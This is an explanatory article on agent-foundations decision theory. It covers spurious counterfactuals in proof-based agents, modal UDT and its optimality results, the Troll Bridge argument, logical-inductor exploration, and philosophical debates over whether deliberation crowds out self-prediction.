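The main alternative to the rule is for the agent to stop reasoning about its own behavior. It replaces itself in U with a simple stand-in that always takes a given action, and works out the payoff for each action this way. A stand-in that always takes the 10 doesn't search for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* develops the idea for the agent in *Embedded Agency*. U becomes a function that takes an agent as input. The operator CounterfactuallyDoing takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and returns a new agent that makes that choice in that situation and otherwise behaves like the old one. The original agent then looks for proofs about what U returns for the modified agents. The modified agents are in effect constant programs, so the proofs are very simple and the order in which the agent finds them shouldn't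 change its choice.

The proposal can fail when other programs can read the agent's code, as the post's author acknowledges. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the agent cooperate. When the agent evaluates cooperating, it shows the opponent a stand-in that always cooperates, so the opponent defects. The opponent also defects against the stand-in that always defects, so the agent sees defection either way and defects too. A commenter replied that the method is basically causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, and so may fail on the problems that led people to proof-based agents. The author answered that the proposal was meant only to let agents that use proofs about themselves make very simple decisions.

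In 2011, Slepnev answered a similar suggestion by saying that the agent first has to find its own copies in the code of U. If it substitutes a stand-in for itself but misses a copy, it concludes that the copy's behaviour is unrelated to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, it then works out how the copy would play against a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. It finds that the copy defects against both, so it defects too.

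The reader who had made the suggestion later improved it. In the new version, the agent first tries to prove which other programs in U return the same action as it does, then replaces all of those with the stand-in at once. This works if the copies have identical code or differ only in their variable names. If the agent can't prove that a real copy returns the same action, it still treats that copy as an unrelated program. Another commenter called this proof step the weakest part of the algorithm. Slepnev's agent doesn't need a separate step to prove equality, because its ordinary search for consequence statements already uses any such proof.

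Another suggestion in the same discussion makes order part of the definition of a counterfactual. When people ask what would have happened if Al Gore had won the 2000 US election, they give up the belief that George W. Bush won Florida but keep the belief that 271 is more than 266. An agent could similarly start from "A()=a" and add the rest of its knowledge one item at a time, in a fixed order of priority, leaving out any item that contradicts what it has already accepted. General laws would come early, and the agent's own source code would come late. The idea was new to Slepnev, who thought that specifying "U except for A" was still the hard part. No one had a principled way to choose the order either, and a different order can change the predicted result of an action.

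## Trying the best outcome first

An agent can get nearly all the protection of the chicken rule without a separate step, just by testing outcomes in the right order. Slepnev described an agent of this kind in 2014. Its usual name is modal UDT, because he wrote it in provability logic, where the box □ is a "modal" operator like "necessarily". The agent has a provability oracle and a finite list of possible outcomes, and its code consists of two loops:

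```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u": return a
    return the default action
```

Suppose the agent is choosing between the two bills, and the 5 comes first in the order of actions. The agent first checks whether taking the 5 provably yields 10. If the oracle returned yes, the agent would take the 5 and get 5, and PA would have proved something false. So the oracle returns no. The agent then checks whether taking the 10 provably yields 10. This follows from the code of U, so the agent takes the 10.

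*From halting oracles to modal logic* turns Slepnev's original wording into code. In that wording, the agent collects every provable consequence statement, then takes the action with the best outcome among them. Searching from the best outcome to the worst leads to the same choice, because the search finds the best provable outcome first. Modal UDT is therefore close to Slepnev's 2010 agent, with an oracle instead of a maximum proof length.

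### Why this order replaces the chicken rule

Suppose PA proves "A()≠a" for some action a. Every consequence statement about a is then provable, including the one with the best outcome. The agent looks for proofs of the best outcome first, so it finds one for a on its first pass through the actions. It then takes a, which makes the statement "A()≠a" false even though PA proved it.

The agent escapes this only if it has already stopped at an earlier action. In that case PA proves that the earlier action brings the best outcome, and since PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome. So either PA never proves that the agent avoids an action, or the agent gets the best outcome on its list.

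Putting the 10-dollar bill first in the order of actions produces the second case. The answer to the agent's first question is then yes. PA can verify this, so it proves that the agent takes the 10 and doesn't take the 5. PA therefore also proves every consequence statement about the 5-dollar bill, including one that gives it a value of 10. These spurious proofs don't affect the choice, because the agent stops before it asks about the 5. Under the explicit chicken rule, PA could not have proved which bill the agent takes.

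If utilities have no upper limit, the double loop has no highest utility to start from, although Benson-Tilsen's agent can still use ∞ as its first guess for every action. A later result by Benson-Tilsen suggests that there is little room for other designs. It covers agents that halt whatever their oracle answers, in universes that just look up a payoff for each action. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large and such an agent always gets the best one, it must take any action that PA proves it avoids. Otherwise, by Löb's theorem, there is a universe where the agent avoids some action however much we raise that action's payoff.

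### Running the loops the other way

If we reverse only the order of the outcomes, the agent takes the 5-dollar bill. It first asks about 0 and gets a no for both bills, because a yes would make it take a bill that doesn't pay 0. It then asks about 5 and gets a yes for the 5-dollar bill.

The reversed code fails without any spurious proof. It is modal UDT for an agent whose goal is to get as little money as possible, and it achieves that goal perfectly. Benson-Tilsen's agent also fails when it tests utilities from lowest to highest, but spurious proofs cause that failure.

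The nesting of the loops matters too. If the outer loop runs through the actions and the inner loop runs through the outcomes from best to worst, the agent tries every outcome for the first action before it looks at the second. With the two bills, the agent can prove some outcome for whichever bill comes first, so it always takes that bill.

### Working out the choice row by row

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn such programs into formulas. Let p stand for "the agent takes action 1" and q for "the utility is 10". In a universe where action 1 yields 10 and any other action yields 5, q ↔ p. If the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA proves that action 1 yields 10, then p ↔ □(p → q). Replacing q with p gives p ↔ □(p → p). Since "p → p" is a tautology, it is provable, so p is true and the agent takes action 1.

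A theorem of provability logic guarantees that an equation like this has a solution whenever each p on the right-hand side is inside a box. Any two solutions are provably equivalent. This is why "the agent's action" is well defined, even though the agent reasons about it.

For longer programs, a table is easier. In row 0, every sentence counts as provable. In each later row, a sentence counts as provable if it is true in all the rows above. After finitely many rows the actions stop changing, and the row where they settle gives the agent's real choice. For modal UDT and the two bills, with the 5 first in the order of actions, the table is:

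| Row | What counts as provable | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything | take the 5 | 5 |
| 1 | whatever is true in row 0 | take the 10 | 10 |
| 2 and later | whatever is true in all earlier rows | take the 10 | 10 |

Row 0 shows what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent. For the sentences in these problems, PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every row. This agent takes the 5 in row 0, so PA doesn't prove that the agent takes the 10.

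The method comes from the standard semantics of provability logic. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used a computer program based on this semantics to check their results about agents that read each other's code. Fallenstein and Soares extended that program to modal UDT in 2015.

### Where the order of the actions still matters

When two actions provably lead to the same best outcome, modal UDT takes the one it checks first, and the choice between them doesn't affect the outcome. When PA proves no consequence statement, the agent takes its default action, which may be bad.

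The order of the actions can also decide the result when PA can't settle the payoffs. Suppose there are two boxes and 10 dollars. The money is in the left box if PA is consistent and in the right box if it isn't. PA is consistent, so the money is on the left. An agent that checks the left box first nevertheless opens the right one:

1. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first question would get a yes, and it would open the left box. PA can prove this from the code.
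2. So PA proves that if the agent opens the right box, PA is consistent and the right box is empty. "A()=right implies U()=0" is provable.
3. PA can't prove that the left box yields 10. The agent would also open the left box if PA were inconsistent, and the box would then be empty, so a proof would show that PA is consistent.
4. The oracle answers no to every question except the last, whether the right box yields 0. The agent opens the right box and gets nothing.

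If the agent checks the right box first, the same kind of reasoning proves that the left box yields 10 dollars, and the agent gets the money. The order of two items in a loop therefore determines whether it gets the 10 dollars, even though there is no tie and the agent never reaches its default action. The agent that fails acts on a proof that it will get nothing, because it has no other proof.

### The optimality theorem

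Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" solves this problem. The left box then provably yields 10, and the agent opens it no matter which box it checks first. Fallenstein proved in November 2014 that if PA can prove that a problem is extensional, there is a true axiom φ with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get in that problem. Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had earlier proved a similar result for agents with a limit on proof length.

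The axiom φ can simply be the true payoff table, which lists the outcome that a program would get by always taking each action. Let u be the best outcome in the table and a an action that brings it. The proof has four steps:

1. If A takes a, extensionality means that it gets the same outcome as a program that always takes a. By φ, that outcome is u. So PA with φ proves "A()=a implies U()=u".
2. The agent therefore stops at this question or at an earlier one.
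3. PA is sound and φ is true, so the agent really gets the outcome in the question where it stops.
4. The outcomes run from best to worst, so every earlier question is about an outcome at least as good as u.

Only step 4 depends on the search order. An agent that tests the worst outcomes first also satisfies the other three steps, but its earlier questions may be about worse outcomes.

Giving the agent the payoff table as an axiom looks like cheating. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* replaces the table with a weaker requirement. A "modal decision theory" is a decision procedure that learns about the universe only through questions about provability. If modal UDT's proof system can prove which action any rival modal decision theory takes in an extensional problem, and which outcome the rival gets, then modal UDT does at least as well as that rival. The proof is much the same. By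 extensionality, the system proves that modal UDT would get the rival's outcome if it took the rival's action, so modal UDT's search stops at that outcome or one at least as good.

A comment on the post simplifies the axioms further, using an idea of Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. Write PA+1 for PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 for PA+1 with the axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. For every extensional problem of this kind, PA+n is strong enough once n is large enough. This follows from the row method, because an agent that uses PA+n can ignore the first n rows of the table. The true payoffs settle after finitely many rows, so if n is large enough, only correct rows remain. According to another comment, the result should also hold for a version of the agent with the explicit chicken rule.

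The designer still has to choose n. No single value is enough for every problem.

### Evil problems

The Less Wrong user drnickbone found an argument that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein formalized it in provability logic. For a given decision procedure T, the universe computes what T would do in this situation and compares that with the action the agent actually takes. The agent gets the best outcome if the two actions differ and the second-best if they match.

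T always matches itself, so it gets the second-best outcome. A trivial program that takes a different action gets the best one. The problem is extensional, because T's choice is a fixed part of the universe and the payoff depends only on the action. People call such a problem "evil".

The optimality theorem is compatible with this because it lets the axioms depend on the problem, whereas an evil problem is defined for an agent whose axioms are already fixed. A version of modal UDT with enough extra consistency axioms can work out what the PA version does, take a different action and get the best outcome, but that stronger version has its own evil problem.

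It isn't clear that evil problems reveal a fault in the agent. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, one reader argued that the rival's better result is unsurprising because it has to compute for strictly longer than T, and that T could do just as well if given the answer to the same calculation. Fallenstein later argued that the trivial program shows what a *different* agent would get. If we ask what T would have got by choosing differently, the natural answer is that the universe would have predicted that choice too and still given T the second-best outcome.

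### Universes that depend on what PA proves

The theorem requires an extensional universe, and it fails in some very simple universes that aren't extensional. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found a pair of these. Both have two actions, a and b, and two outcomes, good and bad:

- In the first universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a, and bad otherwise.
- In the second, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes b, and bad otherwise.

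A program that always takes action a succeeds in the first universe, and one that always takes action b succeeds in the second. But no modal decision theory succeeds in both, because it would have to take action a in every row of its table in the first universe and action b in every row in the second. In row 0, every question gets a yes in both universes, so the theory takes the same action in both.

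Modal UDT succeeds in the universe that rewards whichever action it checks first, and fails in the other universe. Adding consistency axioms doesn't help, because the answer to every provability question in row 0 is still yes for an agent that uses PA+n.

Newcomb's problem becomes non-extensional in the same way if the predictor searches for proofs. Suppose it puts 1,000,000 dollars in the second box only if PA proves that the agent takes just that box. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had worked out on a whiteboard what modal UDT does here, but their program gave a different answer, and they then found a mistake in their proof. In the program's output, the agent takes its default action. The row method gives this result for an agent that checks one-boxing first. If the agent checks two-boxing first, it can prove only that one-boxing yields 0, so it takes one box and finds it empty. Neither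 version gets the 1,000,000 dollars, though a program that always takes one box would.

### A wrong evaluation without a contradiction

In all of these failures, the agent lacks a proof that it needs. A 2015 example from Fallenstein is more troubling, because the agent there has exactly one provable outcome for each action and still chooses badly. The payoffs, written in dollars, are:

- Action 2 always pays 5.
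- Action 1 pays 10 if PA doesn't prove "A()≠1".
- Action 1 pays 0 if PA does prove "A()≠1".

An agent that takes action 1 gets 10, because a sound system can't prove that the agent avoids an action it takes. So action 1 is clearly better. But modal UDT takes action 2, even if action 1 comes first in its order.

The proof uses Löb's theorem on the sentence C, "if A()=1, then PA proves A()≠1":

1. Reason inside PA, and suppose that C is provable. By the payoff rule, "A()=1 implies U()=0" is then provable too.
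2. Suppose also that A()=1. "A()=2 implies U()=5" is provable from the code of U, so the agent's search stops at that question at the latest.
3. The agent took action 1, so it must have stopped earlier, at a proof that action 1 yields 10 or a proof that it yields 5.
4. Either proof contradicts the one in step 1 unless the agent avoids action 1. So PA proves "A()≠1".
5. Steps 2 to 4 derive C from the assumption that C is provable. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

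If the agent took action 1, C would imply that PA proves "A()≠1", which would be false. PA is sound, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The table is short:

| Row | Does "A()≠1" count as provable? | Action | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and later | no | 2 | 5 |

The agent takes action 1 only in row 0, where everything counts as provable and the payoff is 0. So "A()=1 implies U()=0" is true in every row, and PA proves it. It is a spurious counterfactual, but its proof doesn't rely on a proof of "A()≠1", so neither best-first search nor the chicken rule blocks it.

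The protection causes the error. Like the chicken rule, best-first search guarantees that there is some consistent account of what follows from taking action 1. In every such account, the agent takes action 1 because PA "proves" that it won't, which is exactly the condition for getting 0 in this universe.

Fallenstein's main worry was that the agent gets no warning that its evaluation is wrong. If an action has no provable outcome, or several, we know not to trust the evaluation. Here PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Fallenstein had previously shown that whenever each action has exactly one provable outcome, modal UDT chooses optimally as judged by those outcomes. This example meets that condition, but the provable outcome of action 1 is wrong.

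The proof covers only agents that search for proofs in PA. An agent that uses PA+1 takes action 1 and gets the 10. Suppose PA proved "A()≠1". The answer to the agent's first question would then be yes, so it would take action 1, and PA could prove that it does. PA would then be inconsistent. So PA+1 proves that there is no such proof, and therefore that action 1 yields 10. Using PA+1 solves the problem in this universe, but the problem returns if the payoff rule also refers to proofs in PA+1. A designer who keeps strengthening the agent's theory can't be sure that the payoff rule won't refer to proofs in the stronger theory too.

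### Two agents that search for proofs about each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, the order of the tests can decide whether two proof-based agents cooperate. FairBot, in the version of Barasz and colleagues, has no limit on proof length and cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does. Suppose two FairBots have different source code, and let P stand for "the first cooperates" and Q for "the second cooperates". The proof that they cooperate is short:

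1. From the code, PA proves □P → Q and □Q → P.
2. A proof of "P and Q" contains a proof of each. So PA proves that if "P and Q" is provable, then P and Q are both true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q". Both agents cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because each needs a proof to cooperate and defects when it finds none. Barasz and colleagues say this "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry with mutual defection, which seems just as possible because each FairBot would be right to defect if the other did. If each agent instead defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same three steps prove that both defect.

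We can also put both tests in one program. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it defects if PA proves that its opponent defects. If neither test succeeds, it takes a default action. Two of these programs cooperate with each other. If we swap the order of the tests in both programs, they both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 2. In row 0 of the table, each program's first test succeeds, so the program takes the action tied to that test, and the same test succeeds again in every later row.

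FairBots can differ in other ways and still cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages, or one can search for proofs in PA+1 while the other searches in PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against a program that always cooperates. The second test needs the stronger system, PA+1, which can ignore row 0, because in that row even PrudentBot cooperates with the program that always defects. With PA in both tests, two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

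Modal UDT also cooperates with an exact copy of itself. PA proves that the two actions are the same, so cooperating provably yields 2 and defecting provably yields 1. But as with the chicken rule, cooperation can fail if agent A checks "defect" first and agent B checks "cooperate" first:

| Row | A | B | Payoffs for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| 1 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
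| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| 4 and later | default | default | depends on the defaults |

By row 4, each action has had two different payoffs for each agent, so no consequence statement is true in all the earlier rows. Neither agent can prove anything about either action, so both take their default action. If the default is to defect, they each get 1, even though both test the best outcome first and differ only in the order of their inner loops.

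## Agents that predict their own choice with probabilities

Most decision-makers can't prove what their options would bring, so they rely on degrees of belief. Such an agent gives each sentence a probability and takes the action with the highest expected utility. For the two bills, it compares the utility it expects if it takes the 5 with what it expects if it takes the 10. Spurious reasoning can still arise without proofs, because these expected utilities depend on what the agent believes about the cases where it takes each bill. An agent that can predict its own choice may have no sensible beliefs about the case where it takes the other bill.

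### Actions with a probability of zero

The usual formula for the probability of B given A is P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, then "A()=10" has probability 0. As Demski and Garrabrant note, the formula then gives 0/0 for every possible result of taking the 10.

If PA proves that a proof-based agent won't take an action, it also proves every statement about that action's consequences. A probabilistic agent that is certain it won't take an action can't calculate the action's expected value, because that would require dividing by zero. The two agents can still end up making the same choice. If a programmer makes the code return 0 whenever a division fails, the probabilistic agent values the 10-dollar bill at 0 and takes the 5, as it was certain it would.

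A tiny positive probability makes the formula work, but the result can still be misleading. Suppose the agent has these beliefs:

| What happens | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the 5 | 0.999 | 5 |
| A hardware fault makes the agent take the 10 and then lose it | 0.0009 | 0 |
| The agent takes the 10 in the normal way | 0.0001 | 10 |

The expected utility of taking the 10 is (0.0009 × 0 + 0.0001 × 10) / 0.001 = 1, so the agent takes the 5. Its probabilities may be accurate, since an agent that almost never takes the 10 will mostly take it when something has gone wrong. But taking the 10 doesn't cause the fault, and a working agent that took it would have 10 dollars. The low estimate also keeps the agent from taking the 10 when it is working normally, so the estimate stays low.

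The original two-bill universe does not have this fault. U returns 10 whenever A does, so if the agent's beliefs are consistent with that proof and it assigns any positive probability to taking the 10, it values that choice at exactly 10. The agent goes wrong only if taking the 10 is evidence of something else, or if its beliefs are inconsistent with the proof.

### Logical inductors and bets that never pay out

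A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and improves them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against them at limited risk. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build one as a market whose traders are simple programs that bet on sentences. The price of a sentence is its probability.

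In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) has such an agent choose between the two bills every day. It takes the 5 if the market assigns the 5 a higher expected payoff, and otherwise takes the 10. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that settles on the 5, so learning to take the 10 is not guaranteed.

In his construction, a single trader starts with most of the money. It uses conditional bets to push the expected value of taking the 5-dollar bill to 5 and that of taking the 10-dollar bill to 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and the market refunds its bets about the 10 because their condition turned out to be false. The trader therefore loses nothing and does the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much.

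This shows that some logical inductors fail, but not that a typical one does. A commenter asked whether the rich trader was representative. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who worked on these problems, answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. The commenter also suggested funding traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that the bad trader loses money only if the agent sometimes *takes* the 10, so it isn't enough for the market to expect the agent to take it.

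The two-bill problem itself has an easier solution. According to Eisenstat, the agent takes the 10 if the market's prices obey propositional logic and every proved sentence has probability 1. The example stands in for harder problems, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

### Exploration and its costs

Garrabrant considered a fix that resembles the chicken rule. The agent picks a small number ε, such as 0.01, and takes any action whose probability falls below it:

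```
def A():
    if P(A()=5) < ε:  return 5
    if P(A()=10) < ε: return 10
    if the market expects more from the 5: return 5
    return 10
```

The agent now takes the 10 often enough for the bad trader to lose its money, and ends up taking it on all but about a fraction ε of days. Choosing an action at random now and then, which is common in machine learning, has much the same effect. Either way, the agent gets some experience of every action.

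An agent that takes each action at least 1% of the time will sometimes take disastrous ones. If one of its options is a button that destroys the world, it will almost certainly press the button within a thousand decisions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski therefore prefers an agent that experiments only when it judges the information to be worth the risk. But if such an agent believes that a safe action is dangerous, it may never learn otherwise.

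A less obvious problem is that the results of exploratory actions are a poor guide to the results of deliberate ones. Suppose the agent receives the value of its bill plus 100 dollars times the probability that the market gave to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets about 105 dollars, while one that reliably takes the 10 gets little more than 10. But the market sets that probability before it is revealed whether the agent will explore, so on any given day taking the 10 brings 5 dollars more than taking the 5. The agent learns to take the 10 and misses almost all of the 100 dollars.

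The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. While both mostly cooperate, the opponent doesn't predict an exploratory defection, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent defects too once it learns to predict this.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents a result by Eisenstat as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the agent searches for proofs and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. This is essentially Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof lengths. The agent doesn't cross, which Demski finds understandable because it acts only on proofs and can't prove its own logic consistent. He objects only to its certainty that crossing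 would have blown up the bridge.

An agent with probabilities has less of an excuse, because it can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Crossing safely brings 10, crossing when the troll blows up the bridge brings −10, and staying brings 0. The argument has four premises:

- The agent crosses if P(cross) = 0 and stays if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.
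- The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0.
- The agent's beliefs respect logic, so any sentence that its proof system refutes has probability 0.
- The proof system can reason about the agent and the troll, and Löb's theorem applies to it.

Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The derivation is then:

1. Reason inside the proof system, and suppose that C is provable. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
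2. From its code, the agent crossed either because P(cross) = 0 or because it expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. Since C is provable, the agent can't have expected anything but −10 from crossing. That leaves only P(cross) = 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, the proof system proves C.
6. The agent is now certain that crossing brings −10, so it stays.

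Step 6 also requires P(cross) to be above 0, since otherwise the agent would cross. As with the chicken rule, this condition holds if the proof system is sound, provided the agent gives probability 0 only to sentences the system refutes.

The agent stays however small the loss from the explosion, even if it is only 0.000001. An agent that gave the explosion a 1% chance would expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 from crossing. The agent in the argument resembles the one with the hardware fault, except that it believes *every* case where it crosses is abnormal.

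Exploration doesn't help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. With small changes, the same argument shows that the agent stays whenever it isn't exploring. Demski says that a logical inductor can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He doesn't write out the proof for this case. If he is right, the agent's choice depends on whether it has found the proof yet, although the bridge hasn't changed.

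### Replies to the argument

One reader thought the proof-based agent was perfectly sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. It had therefore better not cross. Demski partly agreed, but compared this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves and rejects it, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that a bad player would bungle the next moves. He conceded that it can be reasonable to expect more mistakes after a move that looks bad, but he objected to calling the move bad *only* because of those mistakes. He thought this objection was stronger against the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to think crossing is a bad idea.

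Another reader noticed that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. For example, if the agent crosses when its expected utilities are equal, step 2 no longer holds. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge after a tie. This fixes the argument, but it makes the troll look more like something designed to punish one particular agent.

A technical objection to the proof in the first version was that it used Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. This isn't valid in general, because one can't conclude "A implies B" from "A implies that if B is provable, B is true". The derivation above avoids the problem by dropping both assumptions before it applies the theorem.

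Being unsure of its own logic doesn't help an agent that becomes certain of whatever it sees proved. Stopping before it finds the proof might help, and Demski agreed that an agent with limited time could miss it. But the proof is short, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be very bad, so an agent that stops soon enough to miss the proof may not have learned much else.

A more promising idea is to loosen the connection between proof and belief. In one modified logical inductor, each trader can make only a limited number of bets, so a proof of C might not change the price of C much. Step 3 then fails, and the agent crosses. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this approach "worryingly unprincipled", because trusting proofs more would normally be an improvement but here makes the agent choose worse.

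Demski's own proposal in that post is to give the agent separate beliefs about what each action *would* lead to, without calculating them from conditional probabilities. Suppose these beliefs give crossing a value of 10. Even if C were provable, that value could stay at 10, so the agent would cross for an ordinary reason and the bridge would hold. C would then be provable but false, so step 5 fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of C, the conditional probabilities can also give crossing a value of 10, matching the separate beliefs.

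Demski argues that if the two kinds of belief differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. He therefore wants them to match in real situations and differ only in hypothetical ones, such as the supposition that C is provable. He hadn't worked out how to guarantee this. It would have to follow from how the agent learns, and his post lists many open questions about that.

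### Can someone who is still deciding predict their own choice?

Philosophers have studied a similar problem. Since the 1970s, some have argued that a person who is deciding what to do can't also predict that decision. The usual slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that an agent doesn't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing between, and the strong thesis is that it assigns no probabilities to them at all.

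Wolfgang Spohn used bets to argue for the strong thesis. If you give something a probability of 0.5, you should be willing to pay up to half the prize for a bet on it. Suppose you are choosing between the two bills and can also bet that you will take the 5. You should accept a bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 20, because you can take the 5 and come out 15 dollars ahead. But you should refuse a bet that costs 1 dollar and pays 2, because taking the 5 would then leave you with only 6 dollars. Both bets cost half the prize, so whether you should accept depends on how much you would gain, and no betting rate could serve as your probability of taking the 5.

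The argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's probabilities for its own choices, since a bet changes what the agent wants to do. It rules out such probabilities only if having one requires a willingness to bet on it, a connection Rabinowicz grants mainly for the sake of argument. He also points out that Spohn seems to assume that agents are certain they will act rationally.

Isaac Levi thought that this certainty was a problem. If you know which option is best and are certain that you will act rationally, you are certain that you won't take any of the others. Under the weak thesis, those are then no longer options for you. Levi allowed people to assign probabilities to their future choices, but thought they must give up these probabilities when the time comes to choose. Rabinowicz notes that this is strange, because the evidence for the prediction is still there. He suggests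 that a defender of the thesis could divide the mind into a part that predicts and a part that chooses, and keep some predictions from the part that chooses. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi still held that nobody can coherently predict a choice while deliberating about it.

Spohn and Levi also argued that the probabilities are useless, since you don't need to know how likely you are to take an action to evaluate it. But evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, uses probabilities conditional on the action. The usual formula for these divides by the action's probability. Rabinowicz replies that an agent could have the conditional probabilities without having probabilities for its own actions. This would avoid dividing 0 by 0, but it leaves open what the conditional probabilities should be. An agent could still believe that taking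 the 10 would bring 0 and never find out otherwise.

James Joyce, who answered Levi in 2002, also thought that the bets were a faulty measure of belief. On his account, beliefs about your own decisions are self-fulfilling. Believing that you will take the 10 is part of deciding to take it, so you don't need earlier evidence for the belief. Spurious proofs are self-fulfilling too. A belief that you will take the 10 does no harm by making itself true, but the trouble in the five-and-ten problem comes from a self-fulfilling belief about what the other action would bring.

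In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the strong thesis. His example is a choice between red and white wine at dinner. You may have some idea in advance of which you will choose, and he sees no reason why that prediction should become irrational once you start thinking about the choice. If it did, ordinary decisions would constantly leave gaps in people's probabilities, which would cause problems for standard accounts of conditional probability and of learning from evidence.

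Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek had overlooked the most plausible version of the view. The puzzle, as she describes it, is whether we can rationally take into account, while deciding, evidence of what we are likely to do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that there is no general ban on doing so. Someone who knows they tend to drink too much at parties should leave the car at home, and ignoring the prediction would be irresponsible. But a person can also use such a prediction as an excuse, and the paper tries to separate the two cases.

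*Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives an example of predicting your own action without deciding on it. Neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and tell you they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. But you haven't decided to go, because your prediction is based on evidence about the chip and not on reasons for walking.

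### Comparison with the chicken rule

The chicken rule builds the weak thesis into a program. Levi's agent has a choice only if it is not certain what it will choose, and the rule prevents such certainty in PA. The threshold version goes further than the weak thesis because it also excludes probabilities that are very low but nonzero.

The rule doesn't support the strong thesis, because Garrabrant's agent assigns a probability to each of its actions and uses these probabilities to decide when to explore. Rabinowicz's divided mind is closer to Nesov's version for agents without an oracle, where a proof of the choice can exist as long as the agent doesn't find it before acting.

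*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that you can't always predict a free agent, even if you have full information about it and it decides without randomness. A simple example is a program that receives a prediction of its action and does the opposite. The chicken rule creates the same difficulty for PA, but not for stronger proof systems.

Troll Bridge suggests that the weak thesis isn't enough for good decisions. The agent there gives crossing a probability strictly between 0 and 1, as the thesis requires, but still misjudges crossing completely.

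### Knowing the rule but not the choice

Researchers have recently tried to let an agent know how it decides without knowing what it will decide. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent that could change its own code would have no reason to, a question Benson-Tilsen had raised about the chicken rule. In the paper's model, the agent is certain that it will take whichever action its decision rule ranks highest, but it doesn't know which action that is. It is therefore uncertain whether "I take the 10" is true, and it can calculate what to expect if it is.

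They prove that, under five assumptions, an agent that follows an early version of UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent's estimate of what its rule will achieve is at least as high as the value of the best action. They admit that this is a strong assumption, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. It is also hard to see how an agent could fail to know its choice in a decision as easy as the one between the two bills.

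The paper builds on an observation by Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This is consistent with Troll Bridge, where the argument applies the theorem to ordinary proofs and then requires the agent's beliefs to agree with what those proofs establish.

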